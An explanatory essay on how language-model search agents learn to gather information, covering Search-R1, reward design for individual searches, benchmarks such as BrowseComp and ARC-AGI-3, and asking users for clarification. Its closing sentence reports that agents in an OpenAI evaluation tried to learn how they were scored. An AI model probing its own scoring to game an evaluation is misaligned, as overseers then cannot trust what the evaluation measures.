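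The model continued from this longer context and wrote a second query, "Britney Spears birthplace", which returned McComb, Mississippi. The model then searched for McComb's location, although it already had the answer, and finally wrote "McComb, Mississippi" between answer tags, which ended the run. Another version of the same model, which had learned to reason without a search engine, identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

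### A policy over histories

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a model that can search, the situation is the whole history of the run:

hₜ = (x, u₁, o₁, …, uₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

uₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

oₜ = R(uₜ)

Here x is the question, uₜ is the text the model writes in turn t, and oₜ is the search result. The policy π is the network with its current weights, ~ means "drawn from", and R is the search engine. The run ends when uₜ contains an answer instead of a query. *Think Before You Retrieve* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2025) describes search in much the same terms.

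In the perfume example, h₁ contains only the instructions and the question, so the model is unlikely to write the query "Britney Spears birthplace". It is very likely to write that query given h₂, which includes the passage about the perfume. Fixed retrieval can't produce this second query because it searches with the user's question alone. When the model writes its own queries, its output affects its later input, which engineers call a closed loop.

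Each forward pass still fits the formal reading, since hₜ is its input. The run as a whole fits only if the input includes everything the search engine returns. If someone had changed Spears's birthplace in that copy of Wikipedia, the same question, weights and random draws could have led to a different answer.

A mistake can also affect later steps in the loop. *Search-R2* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which an irrelevant result led the model to the wrong Philippine president, Aguinaldo instead of Quezon, and the error carried over into the steps that followed. With fixed retrieval, a bad passage can lead to a wrong answer but can't affect the next query.

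### WebGPT, ReAct and Toolformer

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could write commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, or stop and answer. The software ignored any other text but counted it towards the maximum number of actions. After each command, the software started a fresh context with a summary of the earlier steps, which was the model's only record of them.

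GPT-3 couldn't use this browser at first because it didn't know the commands. Researchers at OpenAI trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a second model to score answers. In the best version, GPT-3 produced 64 answers to each question and the second model picked one. People preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

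*ReAct* (2022) mostly used prompting instead of training. Its prompts contained examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions. This enlarged the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is added to the context and can influence the next action, but it changes nothing outside the model.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation of why the method works. In tasks such as AlfWorld, a text-based household game, it found that performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could affect the results. This fits the stored-pattern reading fairly well, at least for agents that learn to act only from examples in a prompt.

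In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide which tool to call, when to call it and what to send it, using only a handful of demonstrations for each tool. The tools included a calculator, a calendar and a search engine.

### A reward for the answer alone

Search-R1 learned to search without demonstrations. Its prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information and lets it call a search engine "if you find you lack some knowledge". The prompt also explains the tags, allows any number of searches, and lets the model answer directly if it needs no further knowledge. Jin and colleagues left out advice on how to solve a problem so that they could observe what the training itself produced.

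The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model got no reward for searching, writing a good query or using the tags correctly.

Such a reward can still teach a model to search. Suppose it attempts the perfume question five times. Two attempts use the search engine and end with the right answer, while three name Beyoncé without searching. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, the two successful attempts score above zero, so training makes the tag that opens a search more probable, along with everything else the model wrote in those attempts. If all five attempts had been correct without a search, they would all score zero and teach the model nothing. (The main version of Search-R1 used PPO, an older method that estimates a score for each token with the help of a second network, but the principle is the same.)

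A transcript also contains text that the model didn't write. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the training objective, which in simplified form is

J = Σₜ Iₜ Aₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σₜ Iₜ

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the transcript and Aₜ is its score. Iₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the search engine. If a transcript contains 100 tokens from the model and 400 from Wikipedia, only the model's 100 count. Without this masking, a correct answer would also train the model to produce the Wikipedia passages. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) masks results in the same way, and so does *ModalSearcher* (2026), an agent that also works with images.

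During the first 100 steps of training, the model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer because the model searched more often, although it was not directly rewarded for searching. Searching presumably helped because Wikipedia contained the answers to many of the training questions. With the same reward but a less useful search engine, the model might have learned to search less. Jin and colleagues suspect something similar happened when each search returned five passages instead of three, since the extra passages were often irrelevant and the model may have learned to rely less on the results.

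### How much the training helped

Jin and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights on seven question sets. The scores are the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference. All versions that searched used the same search engine and received three passages per search.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.181 |
| Search-o1, which prompts the model to search while reasoning | 0.206 |
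| Reasoning training, no search | 0.276 |
| Fixed retrieval | 0.304 |
| Search-R1, without masking | 0.343 |
| Search-R1 | 0.431 |

The prompted version did worse than fixed retrieval, so access to a search engine and an instruction to use it were clearly not enough. Part of its gap to Search-R1 comes from the starting model, because the prompted version used one that had already learned to follow instructions, while the best Search-R1 result came from one that hadn't. Search-R1 still scored 0.385 when it started from the instruction-following model, far above the prompted version's 0.206.

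The 0.431 is also the best of four results. With other combinations of starting model and training method, Search-R1 scored between 0.350 and 0.396, which is still higher than fixed retrieval, but by much less.

The best version gained about 16 percentage points over fixed retrieval on the four sets that require combining several facts, and about 8 points on the other three. We would expect this difference if being able to base a second query on the first result matters. The 3-billion-weight version that started from the same kind of model gained almost nothing on two of the four multi-fact sets, so the loop alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

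Exact matching is a strict test because it marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference answer. ReSearch, which used a similar method but trained on only one set of questions, got 43.5% of answers right by exact match on one of the same sets. A language model that checked whether the answers had the same meaning as the reference answers accepted 63.6%.

### Credit for individual searches

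When the model gets a single reward at the end of a run, the unnecessary third search in the perfume example gets the same credit as the two useful ones, and a useful search in a failed run is penalized. *KnowGPO* (2026) calls training on checkable final answers the dominant approach for search agents, and says most systems still use only a yes-or-no reward at the end. Much of the 2026 research aims to add credit for individual searches.

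Search-R2 uses the reward

R = r × (1 + s)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and s is the share of retrieved passages that a separate judge considers useful. A correct answer with six useful passages out of nine earns 1.67. A wrong answer earns nothing however good the passages are, so the model can't profit from collecting passages without solving the problem. During training, the system also cuts off some faulty runs at the step where they went wrong and has the model continue from there.

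The 7-billion-weight Search-R2 model averaged 40.4% on the seven question sets, compared with 35.0% for Search-R1. Cutting off and repairing runs raised the score to 38.9%, adding the reward for useful passages raised it to 39.6%, and training the repair step together with the search raised it to 40.4%. However, the comparison used the GRPO version of Search-R1, and the original PPO version had scored 43.1%.

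Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, need no judge. They delete one search and its results from a finished run and measure how much less probable the correct answer becomes:

Δₜ = S(a* | h) − S(a* | h without turn t)

Here a* is the correct answer, h is the history before the model's final answer, and S is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If S is −0.2 with all the searches and −2.2 without the second one, that search scores 2, which means it made each token of the correct answer about 7.4 (e²) times as probable on average. Deleting the search for McComb's location would probably change S little.

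With a 3-billion-weight model, this method averaged 0.326 after 200 training steps, against 0.263 for Search-R1 under the same conditions. But Jin and colleagues had reported 0.325 for a Search-R1 model of the same size and type after 500 steps. The new rewards seem to produce better results from the same amount of training, though neither comparison shows that they beat the best results of the simple reward. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) also reports gains under matched conditions, and finds that results depend on both the kind of intermediate reward and where training applies it.

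Vijay and colleagues reward the model directly for each query, based partly on how high the search engine ranks the right document. This works even for models with 350 million to 1.2 billion weights. Most of the other evidence also comes from fairly small models. The earlier results that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) surveys are for models with 3 to 32 billion weights.

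### Longer searches and commercial agents

In the controlled comparisons of *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), the agents averaged only about two searches per question. *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026), an agent for much harder questions, may make up to 200 tool calls in one run. It learned only by imitating recorded searches, without reinforcement learning. Other open agents combine the two methods. According to *HyWe* (2026), several first go through an extra stage of training on planning and tool use, then imitate examples, and finally learn from rewards.

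OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025) describes in general terms how the company trained an agent that researches a topic on the web and writes a report. The model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Some tasks had answers that a program could check. Others were open-ended and came with detailed grading criteria, according to Learn Prompting's *OpenAI Released Deep Research System Card*. At least for the checkable tasks, the training resembles Search-R1 on a larger scale.

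### Who performs the search?

Mechanically, the model only writes text. The network produces probabilities and can't open a web page. Writing "Britney Spears birthplace" between two tags has no effect unless a harness sends it to a search engine. The prompt also told the model that search was available and how to request it.

The harness writes some of the text that looks like the model's own. If a Search-R1 model ends a turn without a query or an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A reader of the transcript could mistake this for the model noticing its own error.

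Some harnesses do more of the work themselves. *Harness-1* (2026) keeps the record of documents outside the model, tells the model to finish when the context is more than 75% full, and allows at most 40 turns. When an agent like this stops searching, it may have found enough evidence or reached a limit.

The harness ran the second query, but the model determined that it would be about Britney Spears. Her name wasn't in the prompt, and the harness has no rules about singers or birthplaces. It would have run any other query the model wrote, or accepted an answer without a search.

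Describing the query as a series of probable tokens explains how the model selects it, but doesn't show that the model chose nothing. To argue that it does repeats the redescription fallacy. Nor did the developers make the model's choices when they designed the reward. They decided that correct answers should count, and they picked the questions and the search engine, but they never specified when the model should search or what it should search for.

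Experiments can settle some of this by changing one part at a time. During Search-R1's training, the weights changed while the prompt, harness and search engine stayed the same, so the increase in searches reflects a change in the model. A model can also get new tools while its weights stay the same. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave an existing model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. He writes, "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not." *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) similarly describes an agent that learns on a stored snapshot of the web and then runs on live search, which gives the system newer information without changing the model's policy.

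The same approach helps to sort claims about the perfume run:

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| It chose to search for Spears's birthplace | The model |
| It found the passage in Wikipedia | The system, mainly the search engine |
| Its information was from 2018 | The system |
| It stopped after three searches | The model, which wrote an answer, although the harness's default limit left room for only one more action |
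| It had learned to search more often | The model, as a result of the developers' training |

The system as a whole obtained a fact that it hadn't received with the question. The model probably couldn't have supplied this fact from its weights, because the version without search named the wrong singer. This is information gathering by Russell and Norvig's definition, because the queries changed what the system would read next. The passive reading is therefore wrong about this run. The model contributed more to the run than the harness did, because the model determined what to look for.

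It is harder to tell from a single transcript whether the model searched because it lacked the information. A model that always searched three times, even when it could answer from memory, would have produced the same number of searches. It would also have earned the full reward, because Search-R1's training didn't penalize unnecessary searches.

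## Whether models look for information they lack

A system that looks for information it lacks would search, ask or experiment when it is uncertain, choose actions likely to resolve the uncertainty, and stop once more results would not help. Current models sometimes do each of these things.

### The value of a question

Expected information gain is the average amount by which the answer to a question reduces uncertainty. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, calculate it as

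EIG(a) = H[p(y | a)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ, a)]

Here a is the question or action, y is the answer, θ is the unknown fact, and H is average surprise, as before. The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict. The second measures how hard it would still be to predict for someone who knew the fact, so subtracting it removes noise. If a receptionist tosses a coin to answer "Is room 12 quiet?", even a guest who has slept in the room can't predict the answer, and asking gives no information about the room.

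Suppose a player has to identify one of 16 equally likely objects by asking yes-or-no questions, and the answers are always true. The player starts with log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. If 8 of the objects are alive and 8 are not, the question "Is it alive?" gains 1 bit, because either answer leaves 8 objects, or 3 bits. "Is it the teapot?" will probably get a "no" that rules out only one object. Its expected gain is

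(1/16) × log₂ 16 + (15/16) × log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 bits

A player who halves the set each time needs four questions, while one who names objects one by one needs 8.4 on average.

The formula accounts for only the next answer and leaves out any time or money spent on asking. If searches require either, an agent should stop when the next one probably wouldn't improve its answer enough to be worth it.

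### Searching for what the model already knows

OpenAI's BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that usually take a lot of browsing to answer. Developers often cite scores on it as evidence that their agents can search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined how much those scores depend on searching.

Some models could answer many of the questions without any tools. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, answered 44.5% of them closed-book, the highest score of the six models tested. A question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right, which helps a model that can narrow the answer down to a few candidates. Across BrowseComp and three similar tests, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%.

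The researchers then let agents search a fixed library from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only looked relevant. All six models did worse than with no search at all:

| Model | Closed-book | Searching without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
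| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses from memory, and do badly when they find no confirmation. The scores alone can't distinguish this from two other explanations. Some of the remaining documents closely resembled the missing ones and may have misled the agents, since models often defer to a document that contradicts what they know. Agents might also have sensibly dropped guesses they couldn't support, which would lower their scores when the guesses were right.

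The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In the perfume example from the previous section, the name "Britney Spears" came from a retrieved passage. If the model had guessed Beyoncé and searched for her birthplace, the name would have come from the model. For every model in this analysis, more than half of the queries were based on the model's own guesses, and the share exceeded 60% later in the search. After a failed search, agents often only reworded the query.

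### Is it wrong to search from a guess?

Human experts also search from hypotheses. A doctor who suspects measles looks for signs of measles, which can be very efficient. If the player in the guessing game is already 50% sure that the object is the teapot, asking "Is it the teapot?" gains a full bit of information, the most any yes-or-no question can. A high share of queries based on guesses is therefore not a fault in itself. *LiveBrowseComp* asserts that the dependence on prior knowledge does not affect human searchers, but it does not test this claim.

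Ignoring search results is harder to defend than starting from a hunch. A good searcher drops guesses that the evidence doesn't support and follows unexpected leads. But when the agents retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

Search still helped all these models when the supporting documents were available. With tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on BrowseComp rose by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 points and reached 73.0%. The two final scores were similar, but much more of DeepSeek's came from searching.

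Training can shift this balance. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REDSearcher*, trained a search agent only on questions that a model could not answer without tools. Their agent had the lowest closed-book score of the systems they compared, but it improved substantially once it could search. During reinforcement learning, its average score on four tests rose from 47.4 to 51.3, while its tool calls per question fell from 100.6 to 90.1. Some of the same researchers worked on *LiveBrowseComp*, so these results aren't independent support for that paper's argument.

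### Questions about the last 90 days

The researchers had people write 335 new questions to test how well agents search when they can't rely on memory. Each depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a minor sports result, an earthquake or a newly disclosed software flaw. In one question, the agent has to give the exact name of a program from clues involving a health agency's report, a solar eclipse and the name of the program's Canadian developer. Reviewers discarded a question if they could find older sources for its recent facts, or if any of three people solved it within half an hour.

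Every model scored below 2% closed-book. With search, the scores were well below those on BrowseComp but far above zero. These figures are averages over four attempts, so they are lower than the any-of-four scores above:

| Agent | BrowseComp | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
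| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

The new questions don't seem inherently harder than BrowseComp's. People who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The models' lower scores on the new questions therefore suggest that memory had helped them a good deal on BrowseComp. DeepSeek V3.2, which had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models tested, scored higher than GLM 5.1 and several others on recent facts.

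The same results are strong evidence against the passive reading. The agents could answer almost none of the questions from their weights, so they must have found the information for nearly all their correct answers. Most agents solved about as many questions as the people did, or more. They also took more turns than on BrowseComp, where they settled many questions after one or two searches.

### Searches that were not needed

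A system that looks for what it lacks should search less when it already knows the answer. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't teach this. In Tang, Yang and colleagues' *SAAS* (2026), a model trained this way was searching before almost every answer by step 50, even when its own knowledge was sufficient. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

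When Tang and colleagues gave the model a fixed penalty for every search, it stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed rule about which questions need a search would not work well either, because the answer changes as the model learns. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Their own method has the model attempt each training question several times with search and several times without. If it succeeds often enough without search, every search counts against it. If it succeeds only with search, it pays for the searches beyond the smallest number used in a successful attempt:

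penalty = α × max(0, N − N_min)

Here N is the number of searches in the attempt, N_min is that smallest number, and α is the penalty for each search beyond N_min. If two searches were enough for the perfume question, a run with three would be penalized by α. The penalty applies only to correct answers, so the model can't gain by giving a quick wrong one. It begins only after the model has learned to use the search engine.

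The resulting model, with 7 billion weights, averaged 0.97 searches per question and answered 48.7% of questions correctly across seven question sets. Search-R1 averaged 1.25 searches and answered 42.9% correctly. Another method reached 49.8% but averaged 2.19 searches.

Comparing question sets shows more directly whether a model searches more when it lacks information. Without search, the underlying model correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 8.8% of those in MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. Search-R1 averaged 1.11 searches per question on TriviaQA and 1.38 on MuSiQue, while the model from Tang and colleagues averaged 0.56 and 1.30. The latter's searches thus depended much more on what it lacked, although part of the increase on MuSiQue arises because its questions need more facts.

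### Recognising useless results without acting on them

An agent should also stop using a source that doesn't help. One useless result is weak evidence that a source is broken, since a better query might work. Suppose 10% of sources are broken and a working one returns useless results 40% of the time. After one useless result, the probability that the source is broken rises only to 22%. After five in a row, it is 92%, assuming the results are independent.

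Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents act on such a run of evidence. The agents had up to eight actions to answer a question that required two facts, using a small collection of paragraphs. In some trials, the search tool secretly returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each result, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful or useless, so that the question couldn't affect the agent's next step.

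Every model whose judgements the researchers recorded rated 97% to 100% of the failing source's results as useless. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. They usually kept searching until they ran out of actions.

Stopping the search earlier would often have helped. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without being forced, it answered only one of them at that point. In one run, it recalled a relevant fact about a musician at the sixth step but kept searching.

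The agents might have had good reasons to continue, because the basic prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question counted as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried telling them. When the prompt stated the limit, the small open models did answer, but mostly with their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit from eight actions to sixteen, the models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and were no more accurate. Even when shown a running count of useless results, the small models didn't use it to decide when to stop.

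An agent that stops at a fixed time can look as though it is responding to evidence, because useless results accumulate as time passes. To separate the two, the researchers compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far useless) − P(answer | latest result useless, an earlier one useful)

Δ is positive if the agent stops because of a long run of useless results, and zero if it stops based only on how long it has been running. Without intervention, the four open models had values between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value can be reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful may be ready to answer. In a separate analysis that accounted for this, further useless results still did not make the smaller models more likely to answer.

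Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, the only model that, unprompted, became more likely to stop after a longer failure. In a similar comparison based on when the source actually failed, its difference was +0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.18). It still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where a rule of stopping after five useless results would have applied. The researchers tested it on only 100 questions.

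More reasoning changed the behaviour but did not make it more responsive to evidence. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, compared with 11% with it off. But when a source would have recovered after two failures, it gave up before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

The most reliable solution was a rule in the harness, the software that runs the agent. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness ended the search and allowed it only to answer. This raised the success rate by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over working, failing and recovering sources.

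Real tools fail in less obvious ways, and developers can tune the rule only if they know roughly how often a failing source recovers. In tests with on-topic but unhelpful paragraphs, the agents were worse at recognising failures, and they answered after judging five results useless on 2% to 23% of questions. Some models also did better when the prompt offered a slower backup search. Two of the four open models switched to it after the first useless result.

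The agents keep looking for information when they should stop, which is nearly the opposite of the passive reading. But this also shows that an agent can keep searching for reasons other than its own judgment of what the searches have achieved.

### Knowing when to ask the user

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. If someone asks for "the operating loss" and the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019, the model cannot reliably infer which year they meant, so it has to ask.

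One way to detect such cases is to compare the answers of different models. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If ten models all give the same answer, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 1 bit, which suggests that the request may be unclear. But models can agree because they all make the same unstated assumption, so the method also has another model check whether the request lacks something important.

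Prompting alone often fails to make a model ask for clarification at the right time. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. When instructed to ask first, the model asked for clarification on every question. When allowed to choose, it asked on 41% of the clear questions but only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

They then trained the model with CIGAsk, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both the decision to ask and the usefulness of the user's reply. It scores a reply much as LOTAPO scores a search, by how much the reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. A question about the year would score well if the reply "2019" made the 2019 figure much more probable, while a question about the user's interest in finance would score close to zero. The trained model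 asked about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones, and its answers overlapped much more with the correct ones.

That is a large improvement, but only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, the model would ask for clarification on 36 of every 100 questions, and about 22 of those would already be clear. The method also worked on two other datasets, but the researchers retrained the model for each one, so this doesn't show that the skill carries over from one dataset to another.

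### Choosing which question to ask

Models that ask for missing information can still ask poor questions. AR-Bench, a set of tests from 2025, includes 100 murder cases in which a model questions up to five suspects, and 100 puzzling stories that it has to explain by asking yes-or-no questions. According to *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026), models often ask vague or redundant questions in these tests and struggle to build up useful information over several turns.

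BALAR tries to fix this by dividing the work between a language model and ordinary software. For a patient with headaches, the model might list what is still unclear, such as whether the headaches are acute, chronic or episodic. It labels each possibility as likely, neutral or unlikely, suggests questions, and estimates how likely each answer would be under each possibility. The software turns the labels into probabilities, picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after the reply. If the remaining questions can't reduce the uncertainty enough in the time left, the model suggests a new aspect of the case to ask about.

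Echarghaoui and colleagues compared three ways of choosing from the prepared questions, using 140 medical cases and the same model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| How the system chose the next question | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| At random | 52.1% |
| The model picked it | 61.4% |
| The software picked the most informative one | 67.9% |

The model's own choices seem to have been better than chance but worse than the formula's. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap between the last two rows could be quite different in a larger test. On AR-Bench, with the same model, BALAR beat the best competing method by a relative 14.6% in the murder cases and 38.5% in the puzzles, but the researchers had picked the best settings using those same cases. When they chose the settings on separate cases, BALAR beat the strongest competitor in four of six comparisons across the two AR-Bench tests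 and the medical cases.

In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had 25 turns to question a simulated patient. On its own, it typically asked only two or three different questions and repeated them. After training on BALAR's choices, it asked five to seven different questions. A separate model made the diagnosis from the conversations, and its accuracy rose from 67.5% with the original questions to as much as 75.6% with the new ones.

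### A skill that did not carry over

If training teaches a model how to find out what it doesn't know, that skill should also help with unfamiliar problems. Li and colleagues, whose formula for expected information gain appears above, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and three kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out three hidden logic circuits by testing inputs. In another, it compared pairs of films to learn a simulated user's taste and then recommended a film. In the third, it guessed a secret word from a list of 40, with feedback on each letter.

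The teacher was a small program, not a language model. It kept a probability for each possible solution, always asked the question with the highest expected information gain, and updated the probabilities after each answer. The researchers trained the language model to imitate the program's questions and to write down its beliefs before each move.

| Task | Before training | After training | Teacher |
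|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing down beliefs helped with recommending films. A model trained only to copy the questions recommended the best film 8.5% of the time. Giving it the teacher's questions and answers barely helped, but a Bayesian program that made the recommendation from the model's own questions closed much of the gap to the teacher. The model had gathered much of the information it needed but couldn't combine it into a good recommendation. Copying the questions was enough for the circuits, where the answers are parts of the solution.

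The choice of questions mattered too. Two models were trained only to copy a teacher's questions about the circuits. The model whose teacher chose informative questions solved 92% of cases, while the other, whose teacher used the same beliefs but chose questions at random, solved 50%.

The researchers then trained models on two of the tasks and tested them on the third. All of these models solved the tasks they had trained on, but on the new task none beat the original model by more than the margin of error, and one did worse. The models had learned procedures for particular puzzles rather than a general method of finding informative questions. The experiment used one fairly small model with a single training run per condition, so it doesn't show that larger models trained on many more tasks would have the same limitation.

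### Exploring a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a player explores unfamiliar environments. Its interactive games come with no explanation of the rules or the goal, so a player has to try actions, observe what changes, and work out how to win. The score depends on how efficiently the player does this compared with people, so trying everything at random is a poor strategy. The games used for the official scores are not public, so a model can't easily rely on memory.

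People can solve all the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. According to the foundation's later reports, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A judgment of models' ability to explore based on the March scores would have been badly out of date by September.

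GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and which the foundation uses for comparisons. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The 37-point gap therefore comes from the software around the model.

An agent can benefit from an experiment only if it still has the result when it plans its next move. Better context management may have helped GPT-6 Astra keep and use what it had discovered, although the two scores don't show which feature made the difference. The higher score is the relevant one for judging whether the system can look for information it lacks, though the lower one is more appropriate for comparing models. Even the lower score would be very hard to reach without gathering information, since a player can learn the rules only by acting.

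Agents may also seek information that has little to do with their task. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how they were scored.
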